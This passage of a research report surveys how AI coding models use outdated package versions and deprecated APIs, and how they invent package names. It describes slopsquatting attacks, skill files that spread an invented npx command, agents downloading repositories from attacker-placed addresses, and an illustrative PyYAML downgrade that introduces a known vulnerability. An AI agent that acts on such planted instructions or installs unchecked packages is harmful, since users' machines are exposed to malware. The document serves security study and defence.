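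At least one attacker had already used the same weakness. The documentation of Clerk, a service that handles user logins, could lead an agent to a command whose name matched no package on npm. If npx doesn't find a command on the user's machine, it looks for a package of that name on npm and runs it. Someone then registered the name and published a package that sent information about the user's computer to an outside server. Clerk has since changed its instructions to name the official package, `@clerk/eslint-plugin`.

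A registry lookup gives little protection in a case like this. It can show that a version number is real, because only the package's owner can publish releases under that name. But once an attacker owns the name, the lookup confirms that the package exists and returns the attacker's latest release. An agent has to check who publishes the package, for example by following a link from the vendor's official code repository. A later knowledge cutoff would help only if the model had learned the correct name and used it instead of the one on the vendor's page. Relying on memory over a current source is what caused problems in DeepSeek's GitHub Actions runs.

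Most `llms.txt` files probably pose no danger, because almost nobody reads them. Ahrefs, which sells web traffic analysis, studied 137,000 domains and found that 28% published such a file. In May 2026, 97% of those files received no visits. The domains include many ordinary websites that a coding agent would have no reason to consult, so the figure is weak evidence about software vendors, whose installation instructions an agent looks for when a user asks it to set up their product.

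## What goes wrong when an agent remembers an old interface?

When an agent calls a function that a package's maintainers have since changed or removed, the program usually stops with an error that the agent can read and use to correct the call. It is worse if the old call still works but does something unsafe, or if the agent gets rid of the error by installing an older release that accepts the call. Most of the evidence on outdated calls concerns Python code written by models that had no tools.

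### Deprecation and removal

A package's interface, or API, is the set of functions and other parts that programs can use. When maintainers want to withdraw a function, they usually announce that it is deprecated, name a replacement and keep the old function working for a while. Once they remove it, any code that still calls it fails.

*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library PyTorch. PyTorch's maintainers deprecated the function `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021. Training code that spans this period contains three names for the same calculation.

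*Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) traced 830 deprecated functions, methods and classes in 33 libraries. The old call still ran after the deprecation notice in 68.6% of cases, which suggests that users got no grace period in the rest. By August 2025, 91% of the old items had lost their original definition, stopped working or both. These two events can happen years apart, because maintainers sometimes delete the old code but keep its name as an alias for the new code.

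Most of the replacements took the same parameters as the originals, so an agent that knows the new name can often fix a call by changing only the name. But He and Xiao included only items with a named replacement, and calls to functions that maintainers withdraw without one are harder to fix.

Maintainers also withdraw functions for different reasons. PyTorch replaced `torch.lstsq` with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in a reorganisation, so the old name is inconvenient but not dangerous. Requests deprecated `get_connection` after a security fix, and custom code built on the old function may still have the certificate problem. The benchmarks described below group changes by form, such as a new name or a different argument, so their results don't show how many outdated calls are dangerous.

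### Deprecated calls in older models

Wang, Huang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind PinTrace) ran the first study of how often models write deprecated calls. They collected 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries: NumPy, Pandas, scikit-learn, SciPy, seaborn, TensorFlow, PyTorch and Transformers. They then searched public code for uses of these functions and found 9,022 outdated contexts, where the developer had called the old function, and 19,103 up-to-date ones, where the developer had called the new one.

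The researchers cut each piece of code just before the call and had seven models write the next line. The models included GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, and all are now several generations old.

The models wrote either the deprecated function or its replacement in only 9–23% of completions. In those completions, they chose the deprecated one 70–90% of the time in outdated contexts, 9–18% of the time in up-to-date ones, and 25–37% of the time overall. Counting all completions, CodeLlama wrote the deprecated function in about 19% of outdated contexts and 3% of up-to-date ones.

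The large difference between contexts suggests that the models mostly followed the surrounding code. An agent is therefore more likely to write old calls when it edits an old project than when it starts a new one. Old calls may be the right choice if the project uses an old release that lacks the new function. The study did not account for the release each project had installed, so some of the calls it counted as deprecated were probably correct.

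Wang, Huang and colleagues also blame the training data, which mixes old and new code, and the models' lack of information about deprecation when they write code. They suggest simple renames are especially hard, because the code around the old and new functions looks the same. In PyTorch, where many functions had only moved, the rates of deprecated function use were 50–70%, compared with under 20% in NumPy. But the pattern is inconsistent. The code around old and new functions differed about as much in seaborn as in NumPy, yet seaborn's rates ranged from 20% to 60%.

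The researchers tested two fixes, both of which need a list of old functions and their replacements:

- **ReplaceAPI** deletes the deprecated call and everything after it, inserts the new function's name and lets the model finish the line.
- **InsertPrompt** adds a comment that instructs the model to use the new function, then has it write the line again.

ReplaceAPI produced the new call in 85–99.6% of cases, but the finished line matched the developer's own line in only 31–48%. In one failure, ReplaceAPI inserted `tf.saved_model.load` and the model continued with `_meta_graph_def`, creating a nonexistent function name. ReplaceAPI also requires control over how the model generates text, which closed-model companies don't give users. InsertPrompt works with any model, but its success rate ranged from 26% to 97%. According to *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), later researchers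 have tried to change the models themselves, either by editing in the new function or by suppressing the old one.

### Newer models and version-specific code

Researchers have since moved from counting deprecated calls to testing whether a model can write code for a particular release. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah et al., 2025) contains 328 problems based on changes in 26 Python libraries. Each problem names a version, and hidden tests run the model's code with that version installed. One problem is to draw a type of chart in seaborn 0.13.0. GPT-4o-mini failed the test because it used the deprecated argument `bw`, which that version replaces with two new arguments.

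The leading models of the time solved 48–51% of the problems. Nearly all the versions came out before the models' training data ended, so the benchmark mainly measures whether models can tell known versions apart. It also has no matching set of problems about functions that never changed, so ordinary programming mistakes account for an unknown share of the failures.

When the researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet the error from a simple test and let it try again, its success rate rose from 49% to 66%. Many models gained 10 to 20 percentage points, and some gained more. A coding agent normally gets this kind of feedback, so its finished code contains fewer outdated calls than a model's first answer. But feedback helps only if the old call causes an error or a test covers it.

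*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison between functions that had changed and those that had stayed the same. It tracked over 16,000 functions and methods across 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, and tested models separately on each group. The tasks included choosing the right function and recalling its arguments.

| Model | Score on unchanged functions | Score on changed functions | Difference |
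|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

The best models lose about six points when a function has changed. This is far less alarming than GitChameleon's failure rate of about half, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. The models answered without extended reasoning. When the researchers allowed it for three models, scores rose overall, but the gap between changed and unchanged functions still widened in newer releases.

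When models chose the wrong function, most of their errors were either other real functions from the requested version or invented names that exist in no version. They rarely picked a function that exists only in other versions. They mixed up versions more often with arguments. When they had to list all of a function's arguments, 6–14% of their answers belonged to a different version.

Stating the version number in the prompt did not improve accuracy. Adding a description of the function raised accuracy by 10–20 points, which Cipollone and colleagues present as a benefit of documentation. But the description also specified what the missing function should do, so some of the gain probably came from a clearer task.

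Models in *LibEvoBench* did worst on changed functions in the newest releases. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. On 316 tasks run with an older and a newer set of libraries, Kimi-K2.5 passed 32% with the older set and 41% with the newer one. Two OpenAI open models also did about 10 points worse with the older set.

Both results would make sense if models know releases from a middle period best. Little code has been written with recently added functions, and the code models write by default is too modern for very old releases. Some of the failures on the older set may also come from the tasks, which the researchers adapted from an existing benchmark.

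Even a model that has been told about a change may use the new function incorrectly. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models descriptions of 270 real changes made after December 2023. About 75% of the resulting programs used the change at least partly, and 43% of those ran. With full documentation, the share that ran rose to 66%. When models failed to use the change, they called the old interface in only 16% of cases and left the function out altogether in 42%. Most of these models were small or old, so current ones would probably do better.

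### Remembered versions that don't install

In the studies above, the researchers chose the package versions. PinTrace examines what happens when models write the code and choose the versions themselves. For each task, Wang and colleagues started with a clean Python 3.12 environment and tried to install every version the model had specified. They then ran a type checker, a program that examines code without running it, to find calls the installed packages don't support. In the comment format, the share of tasks that passed both steps ranged from 19.7% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

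The lowest figure exaggerates the version problem because 337 of MiniMax-M2.5's 803 failures were basic syntax errors unrelated to package versions.

Installation errors were the most common cause of failure for every model, affecting 124 to 472 of the 1,000 tasks. Most often, the package versions a model had specified could not be installed together because their requirements conflicted. Errors that could indicate an outdated call, such as a missing function or a wrong argument, accounted for 40 to 176 tasks. These counts are probably too low because the type checker never ran on tasks that failed to install.

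The type checker also rejects some working code. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4's code for 724 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark with tests that execute the code. The installer and type checker together had rejected the code for 164 tasks, but it passed the tests for 59 of those (36%). The paper reports a false alarm rate of 8.15%, which divides the 59 by all 724 tasks. The static results therefore overstate how much of GPT-5.4's code is broken. The problem is smaller for models with many failed installations, because code can't run without its packages.

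An old package version that doesn't install can't expose anyone to its security flaws. In 19.9% of PinTrace tasks, GPT-5.4's answer included a known-vulnerable version but failed the compatibility check. In another 26.3%, its answer included a known-vulnerable version and passed, the highest share of any model. MiniMax-M2.5's share was only 7.6%, because so much of its code failed the check. A model that gets better at choosing versions that install, but not at avoiding vulnerable ones, could therefore put more vulnerable packages into use.

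### Why a newer Python breaks old versions

Wang and colleagues repeated the compatibility check on BigCodeBench tasks with four versions of Python. These are the percentages of tasks that passed when models wrote a version beside each import:

| Model | Python 3.8 | Python 3.10 | Python 3.12 | Python 3.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.6 | 90.8 | 34.2 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.4 | 92.3 | 41.1 | 19.2 |
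| GPT-5.4 | 9.5 | 74.8 | 78.7 | 27.8 |

DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from 90.8% on Python 3.10 to 34.2% on Python 3.12. Python 3.12, released in October 2023, removed distutils, a module that many older packages need during installation. The researchers attribute the fall largely to this removal.

The removal of distutils is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the main PinTrace experiment, it accounted for between 8 and 134 failed installations per model, a minority of the failures for most models. Python 3.12 had already removed distutils, yet GPT-5.4 did slightly better on that version than on 3.10, then lost 51 points on 3.14.

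A broader explanation is that a package release usually works only with the Python versions its maintainers supported at the time. The package versions DeepSeek-V3.2 recalls suit Python 3.10. GPT-5.4 seems to recall newer releases, which would explain why it does well on 3.12 but badly on 3.8. If this explanation is right, the versions every model remembers will stop installing as new Python versions come out, though GPT-5.4's will last a little longer.

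When models left out the version, the results reversed, with GPT-5.4 passing 15% of tasks on Python 3.10 and 92% on 3.12. The low score on Python 3.10 is largely due to PinTrace's rule of filling in the newest release when no version is given. An ordinary installer would instead look for an older release that supports the machine's Python version.

### Swapping in neighbouring versions

Wang and colleagues tested whether the versions or the code caused the failed installations by keeping the code fixed and changing only the versions. They used tasks that had failed to install and whose versions had no known CVE. For each package that caused the failure, they tried up to three releases before the model's choice and up to three after it, with at most 40 combinations per task.

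Switching to a neighbouring version made the packages installable in 17% of GPT-5.4's tasks and 55% of Qwen3-30B's, with the other models in between. Across all ten models, this repaired 746 of 1,657 installations (45%). In 526 of those 746, the unchanged code also passed the type checker.

Installation happens before any code runs, so the wording of the code could hardly have caused the installation failures. The type checker, which can detect code that needs functions missing from the neighbouring release, found no problem in 71% of the repaired cases. In those cases, the model had written usable code but paired it with a version that didn't install. Giving models a current, checked version for each package also raised compatibility sharply for most models.

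More than half the tasks stayed broken, so the experiment doesn't show that version choice caused every failure. Those tasks may have needed a more distant release, a different Python version or a different package, which is why the researchers call their rates lower bounds.

Only five of the 746 repairs introduced a new CVE, so small version changes rarely made a safe choice unsafe. But every task started with versions that had no known flaws, and no version moved by more than three releases. The published totals also don't separate upgrades from downgrades. An agent that goes back several years to find a function it remembers takes a larger risk than the experiment measured.

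### How a compatibility error becomes a security flaw

The following example is an illustration, not an observed run. PyYAML is a Python package that reads YAML, a text format many programs use for their settings. A YAML file can contain instructions for creating Python objects, and if the package follows them without restriction, a malicious file can run commands on the machine. For years, programmers commonly read YAML files with `yaml.load(f)`. The safer function, `yaml.safe_load(f)`, accepts only plain data such as text, numbers and lists.

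Since version 6.0, `yaml.load` has required a second argument that specifies a loader, which determines what the file may contain. Suppose an agent installs the newest PyYAML and writes `yaml.load(f)` from memory. Python stops with an error about the missing argument. The agent can make the script run in at least three ways:

| Change | Does CVE-2020-14343 apply? | Could a malicious file run commands? |
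|---|---|---|
| Write `yaml.safe_load(f)` | No | No |
| Keep `yaml.load(f)` and install PyYAML 5.3.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Write `yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.UnsafeLoader)` | No | Yes |

PyYAML 5.3.1 accepts the old call with a warning and uses a loader that was supposed to block dangerous instructions. CVE-2020-14343, which the maintainers fixed in version 5.4, is a way around that protection. By downgrading, the agent replaces a harmless error with a known vulnerability. Pinning the project to the old release also exposes any other code in it that uses PyYAML to the same flaw.

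The third change is just as dangerous and harder to detect. The agent calls the function in an unsafe way, but the package is current, so a tool that compares version numbers with a vulnerability database will not flag the problem.

A test with an ordinary settings file would pass after any of the three changes. The risk from the second or third depends on where the file comes from. A script that reads only its owner's settings is at little risk, but an attacker could take over the server of a website that accepts YAML files from strangers. Current models may well write `safe_load` from the start, since programmers have recommended it for years. The same choice arises whenever maintainers restrict a function for security reasons and an older release still allows the old call.

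The benchmarks in this section don't measure how often agents choose to downgrade. *GitChameleon 2.0* fixes the library version in advance, and the models in PinTrace could not install anything. Agents can downgrade, as DeepSeek's search for a Kotlin release that worked with Java 7 showed, although that project needed an old version. To measure unjustified downgrades, researchers would need complete records of agents' runs, where they could look for an error about a changed function followed by the installation of an older release.

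## Are invented package names part of the same problem?

Invented package names are only partly the same problem. Most have never belonged to a package, so a later knowledge cutoff would not get rid of them. Outdated knowledge can explain a smaller set of bad names, such as those for packages that have been renamed or removed from a registry, and for projects newer than the model's training data.

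Some security researchers group the two problems together. According to *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), Tencent's Xuanwu Lab uses the term "phantom dependencies" for both the old versions that models tend to suggest and the package names they make up. The grouping makes sense because in both cases a model writes something plausible from memory without checking the registry. But the consequences differ, because an invented name may belong to a stranger, while an old version still comes from the right maintainers.

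### How models invent names

Package names follow conventions, so pieces of text that are each likely can combine into a name that nobody has registered.

Sometimes an invented package name merges two real ones. The npm package jscodeshift makes the same change across many JavaScript files, and react-codemod is a collection of such changes for React. A model combined the two names into react-codeshift, which did not exist until a security researcher claimed the name in January 2026.

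A model can also mistake the name used in code for the name on the registry. Python programmers who want to extract tables from PDF files install `tabula-py` but write `import tabula`. A model that bases the install command on the import will install `tabula`, a different package on PyPI. Schipper (2026) points out in *Slopsquatting* that this package is a text table formatter by an unrelated author, last released in November 2012. The installer reports no error, so the mistake becomes apparent only when the PDF code fails.

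Models also invent package names by extending naming conventions. Names on npm can start with a scope, such as `@ember/`, which belongs to one organisation. Programmers who use Ember, a framework for building websites, import modules with names like `@ember/service`, but Ember supplies these modules only inside its main package. A model that tries to install `@ember/service` separately is requesting a package that doesn't exist. Attackers can't exploit this mistake, because only Ember can publish under its scope.

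It is unclear how common each pattern is. 張 reports that 38% of invented names merge two real ones, but that figure seems to come from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which counted how many single-character changes separated each invented Python name from the nearest real one. The distance was three to five changes for 38% of the names, which doesn't show whether a model had combined two real names. Another 13% were one or two changes away, and 49% were at least six away, so most of the names were not simple misspellings. About 9% were real JavaScript packages that the model had suggested for Python.

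### How slopsquatting works

To prepare for slopsquatting, an attacker asks models many ordinary programming questions and collects the names of any packages they suggest that don't exist. Malware published under one of those names can run during installation or when a program first uses the package. Typosquatting, an older attack of this kind, relies on people mistyping a real package name.

Slopsquatting takes little effort. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews a first upload. But the attack works only if models invent the same names repeatedly, because a name that a model invents only once is useless to an attacker.

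Many invented names recur. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Limiting the models to their most likely tokens slightly increased the rate of invented names. These results suggest that an invented name is often the model's most likely answer rather than an unlucky random choice.

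### The first large measurement

Spracklen and colleagues presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama, on two sets of prompts. One set consisted of popular Stack Overflow questions, and the other of programming tasks that a model wrote from the descriptions of popular packages. The models generated 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.

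Few of the answers contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed and which packages it would use for the task. They compared the package names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm in January 2024. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 440,445 (19.7%) referred to packages that did not exist, and these included 205,474 distinct names.

The often-quoted figure of one in five mostly reflects open models, where 21.7% of the package names in the output were invented. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, averaged 5.2%, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate at 3.59%. Even the best open model, a small version of DeepSeek, had a rate of 13.6%.

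The rates also depend heavily on the questions asked. An earlier test by the security researcher Bar Lanyado found rates of 24% for GPT-3.5 and 22% for GPT-4, whereas Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.8% and 4.1% for the same models.

The 16 models mostly invented different names, even though several models came from the same family. 81% of the names were never produced by more than one model. An attacker would therefore have needed to know which model the victims used, or to find a name that several models shared.

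### The same prompts in 2026

Churilov, an independent researcher, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The paper's fourth version, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier figures.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
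| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

The wide gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among leading models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the test, did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 3.63% is nearly the same as GPT-4 Turbo's, so the best commercial models seem to have made almost no progress since 2024.

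The last column makes GPT-5.4-mini look better than it is. The model gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. About 3.1% of the answers that did contain usable code had an invented name, which puts the model in the middle of the group.

The comparison with 2024 is rough because the two studies collected names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements in the code, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list packages. The newer models may also have trained on the prompts, which have been public since January 2025. That would make the 2026 rates too low.

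The change of method may also help explain why JavaScript had the higher rate in 2024 and Python has the higher rate now. Python's import names often differ from its package names, and Churilov could recognise only about 1,157 of the most common cases. Rarer ones still count as invented packages, which inflates the Python figures somewhat.

The models answered questions without tools, and Churilov explicitly excludes agents that can look packages up, so the table shows only how often a model's first answer contains an invented name. Invented names probably end up in an agent's finished project less often, because an installer's error would usually alert the agent.

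### Why the earlier figures were too high

The first three versions of the paper gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, and news articles still quote those figures. Those versions compared the models' answers with the package lists from the 2024 study, which were out of date by April 2026, so they counted any newer package as invented.

In November, Churilov checked every name against the live registries. A name counted as missing only if two separate lookups failed in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. For packages that existed, Churilov compared the creation date with the date of the model's answer and counted any package published after the answer as invented.

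The new checks and filters lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5's invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Most of the difference (189 mentions) came from correct import statements that the earlier versions had mistaken for package names. Another 51 mentions referred to packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept.

*Names Can Hurt* shows how easily this kind of mistake can distort a result. In that study, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested small local models with a program that flags suspicious package names, and concluded that half of the flagged names were already on PyPI as lookalikes of real projects. But 36 of those 90 flags were for `pil`. `PIL` is the correct name for importing pillow, so many of these flags probably referred to working code. Several other flagged names, including `tabula` and `skimage`, are also correct import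 names.

### Names that every model invents

All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in the study but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of any of the five models.

Not all of the 104 names are available to register. The security company Socket reviewed the 16 npm names and considered 12 open to attack, while the other four are in Ember's scope. PyPI prohibits some names and treats others as duplicates of existing packages. Its security team said that outsiders could register 41 names from an earlier version of the list, but there is no updated figure.

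Churilov suggests that models invent the same package names because companies train them on the same public text. If many tutorials refer to a package by an informal name, every model can learn it. This would also explain why 54 of the 104 shared names differ from a real package name by only one character. That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two registries hold about five million names, so many short strings are close to a real name by chance.

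### How often someone registers an invented name

Churilov privately sent the list of shared names to PyPI and Socket on 29 April 2026. A day later, the list was accidentally added to the study's public code repository, where it stayed until 7 November. This created a natural experiment, because people could read some of the invented names online while the rest had never been public.

By November, 25 of the 2,282 invented names had been registered, or 1.1% in about six months. The rate was almost the same for published names (1 of 104) and unpublished ones (24 of 2,178). The main comparison matched published names with similar unpublished names that four of the five models had invented. None of the 87 published names in that comparison had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished ones.

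Publication had no detectable effect, but the experiment could have reliably detected only a large one. If 1% of unpublished names are registered, about 10.5% of published names would have had to be registered for the experiment to reliably detect a difference. The study's confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but it is based on only two registrations in one group and none in the other.

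The list also attracted little attention. Churilov knows of only 20 downloads of the archive that contained it and one public copy of the repository, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a popular website published such a list.

Most of the 25 registrations may have nothing to do with slopsquatting. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the packages, one was empty, and another was a reserved name. The remaining one contained malware, and npm removed it. Developers also choose plausible names for ordinary projects, and the study has no comparison group of plausible names that models did not invent, so it can't show whether being invented by a model makes a name more likely to be registered.

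By a rough calculation, an invented name would rarely lead to a real package. If 4% of a model's package mentions are inventions and someone registers 1% of those names within six months, about four mentions in 10,000 would refer to a newly registered package, and only some of those would be malicious. This assumes that registered names come up as often as other invented names. An attacker would choose the most frequent ones, which would raise the figure.

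### react-codeshift

The best-documented case of an invented package name spreading is react-codeshift. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, was looking for documentation in which people had written npm commands for packages that did not exist. Eriksen found react-codeshift in 237 GitHub repositories and registered the name with a harmless package on 14 January 2026 (Eriksen, 2026, *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*).

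All 237 repositories traced back to a single change in October 2025, when someone added 47 model-written "skills" to a public collection. A skill is a text file of instructions for an agent on how to do a particular job. Two of these skills included an instruction to run react-codeshift with npx. About 100 repositories were direct copies of the collection, one user copied the file into more than 30 projects, and someone translated it into Japanese.

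The case shows how one mistake can spread. The 237 repositories only contained instructions that mentioned the package, so 張 is wrong to report that they automatically downloaded it. The number also does not show that models invented the name 237 times.

Some agents probably did follow those instructions, though nobody was harmed. According to Eriksen, a new npm package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads from automated scanners on its first day and none afterwards, but react-codeshift kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents, which is plausible, although download counts don't show who is downloading.

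Once the name was in a skill file, the model's knowledge hardly mattered. An agent that followed the file's instructions would have run the command whatever its training cutoff, although one with perfect knowledge of npm might have noticed the mistake.

### huggingface-cli

In an earlier test, Lanyado published a harmless package called `huggingface-cli` on PyPI. That is the name of a real command for downloading AI models, but the command comes with a Python package called `huggingface_hub`, so a model can easily output the command's name as the package name.

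Spracklen and colleagues cite Lanyado's work as proof that slopsquatting is practical, because people downloaded the test package and other projects added it to their dependencies. The test shows that a wrong name can enter real software, but it is less clear that models were responsible, because a person who had used the command could easily guess the same package name.

### Has slopsquatting claimed any victims?

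Several reports describe real malware campaigns as slopsquatting, but none of them identifies a victim who installed malware because a model had invented its name.

The largest campaign hit npm in August 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* counted 788 packages that download a program that steals data and controls the computer remotely. Despite its title, the report says only that the names "appear" to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. The Hacker News (2026) quoted Paul McCarty, a researcher at OpenSourceMalware, using the same wording.

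Neither OpenSourceMalware nor Sonatype, which also investigated the campaign, reports that any model suggested one of these names. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes names that a program seems to have assembled from recurring fragments such as "bigops" and "bnpl". Many of the packages had version numbers starting with 35, unusually high for a new package.

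Those details fit another attack, dependency confusion, at least as well. In that attack, someone publishes a package with the same name as a company's private one but a higher version number, so that the company's installer picks the public copy. The malware also mentions two Russian financial companies, and "bnpl" is a common abbreviation for "buy now, pay later", so the attacker may have been guessing the names of private packages at such companies. This is only an inference. Researchers could test the slopsquatting explanation by asking several models for packages of this kind and checking whether any of the 788 names come up.

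A similar problem arises with PhantomRaven, a campaign that began in August 2025 and was discovered by the security company Koi. *PhantomRaven Attack Exploits NPM’s Unchecked HTTP URL Dependency Feature* (2025) describes the campaign's first step as using package names that models invent. Red Hot Cyber gives slopsquatting a "special role" in what appears to be the same campaign, whose packages steal passwords and access tokens. These reports are better evidence of an attacker's method than a random-looking name is, but they do not show that a model led any particular victim to the malware.

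The closest thing to a real incident is a near miss described in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026). A coding agent recommended a package to an engineer at the software company Softjourn. The model had invented the name, and an attacker had already published malware under it. The engineer followed a company rule to check such packages by hand, saw that the project was only a few days old with almost no downloads, and did not install it. The account is second-hand, so it is hard to tell how anyone established that the model had invented the name.

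Attackers can also influence models without using invented names. 張 describes a campaign by a group linked to North Korea that published working packages with documentation written to make models recommend them. If this account is right, a later knowledge cutoff could increase the risk, because newer training data would be more likely to include that documentation.

The lack of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that slopsquatting is rare. An installer's log records which package it installed but not whether a person, a web page or a model came up with the name, so a victim might never learn that a model was involved. Still, slopsquatting has mostly just been shown to be possible, whereas agents have already added many package versions with known vulnerabilities to real projects.

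### Where outdated knowledge does play a part

Invented Python package names rarely match deleted packages, which suggests that most of them are not names of old packages from the training data. Spracklen and colleagues compared the 76,489 Python names that their models had invented with 12,871 packages that had been on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but were gone by January 2024. They expected many matches but found only 133, or 0.17% of the invented names.

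The small change in the best models' rates since 2024 supports the same conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained on much newer data than GPT-4 Turbo, yet it invents package names about as often. The two studies used different methods, so this comparison is uncertain, but newer training data has clearly not solved the problem.

Models are somewhat more likely to invent package names when a question concerns a recent topic. All the models that Spracklen and colleagues tested on Python invented names more often for questions and packages that became popular in 2023 than for older ones, by about 10% on average. The researchers attribute this at least partly to knowledge cutoffs.

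The 2026 results cast doubt on that explanation. Churilov used the same prompts, and all five models still did worse on the ones from 2023. The combined rate was 3.1% for Stack Overflow questions from 2023 and 2.3% for older ones, and 5.4% and 4.8% for the model-written tasks. But 2023 was no longer recent for models released in late 2025 and 2026. More likely, people have written less about those packages than about long-established ones, so the models had less text about them to learn from.

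Outdated knowledge is a more plausible explanation when models suggest the names of removed malware. Churilov found that models suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malicious packages, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The models may have learned these names from pages that mentioned the packages before the registries removed them. The invention rates in the table exclude these names because the packages once existed.

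But the study does not test whether the models learned these names in training or made them up. Attackers choose plausible names and models tend to produce them, so both could arrive at the same name independently. The 13 npm names are also less dangerous than they sound, because npm has replaced each malicious package with a harmless placeholder. Socket treated names with such placeholders as unavailable to attackers. The 10 PyPI packages are gone, and it is unclear whether anyone could register their names again.

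Renamed packages are the clearest case of outdated knowledge, and studies of invented names mostly miss them. The old package usually stays in the registry, as in Koniukhova's test, so a model that suggests it is naming a real package. If the maintainers delete the old package, the name the model learned no longer exists in the registry, and someone else may be able to claim it.

Very new projects can also force a model to guess. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied GitHub repositories, whose addresses contain an owner's name and a project name. Users often give an agent only the project name, which may be unrelated to the owner's name. The six models in the study invented the owner for 92% of recent trending repositories, nearly all of them created in 2025. Spira and colleagues report that the error rate depends partly on when a repository was published.

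Coding assistants such as Cursor and Windsurf made the same mistake in tests. In 35% to 100% of attempts, depending on the product and model, they downloaded a repository that the researchers had placed at a wrong address. Although the assistants could run commands, they did not always check the repository's owner first.

For these repositories, missing knowledge directly causes the model to invent an owner, and a model trained after a project became well known would be more likely to name the right one. The 92% figure does not apply to packages, because `pip install` and `npm install` need only the package's name, which the user has often already given.

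## Can instructions, retrieval or retraining keep a model current?

None of these remedies keeps a model current on its own. The most effective remedy for old versions is giving the model a checked version number for each package before it writes code, but this works only while someone keeps the list of versions up to date. Telling a model to avoid vulnerable versions does almost nothing. Researchers who change the models themselves have mostly tried to stop them from inventing package names, and their methods don't teach a model which release is current.

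### A warning in the prompt

Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions before they start working. In August 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a guide to writing such instructions for AI code assistants. One obvious instruction is to avoid package versions with known flaws.

Wang and colleagues tested that instruction with PinTrace. All ten models repeated the 1,000 tasks in the comment format, where a model writes a version beside each import, under four conditions:

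- **No help:** the original prompt.
- **Warning:** the same prompt with an instruction to avoid versions with known CVEs.
- **Version anchoring:** a prompt that supplies a checked version for each listed package.
- **Anchoring with documentation:** the same versions, plus the names and arguments of 20 relevant functions.

These are the shares of tasks with at least one known-vulnerable version, for six of the models:

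| Model | No help | Warning | Anchoring | Anchoring with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.7% | 36.8% | 23.0% | 24.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% | 26.6% |

The warning changed the result by 2.2 percentage points or less for nine of the ten models. For the tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the vulnerable share of package versions rose from 38.6% to 46.6%.

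Wang and colleagues don't explain this rise, but another of their results may help to. On the BigCodeBench tasks, the warning raised the share of Claude's programs that passed the compatibility check from 16% to 38%. That would happen if Claude chose newer versions, or if it left out more version numbers and PinTrace filled in the newest release. Some of those newest releases, such as Django 6.0.1, probably count as vulnerable only because PinTrace's two lists have different dates, so part of the rise may be an artefact.

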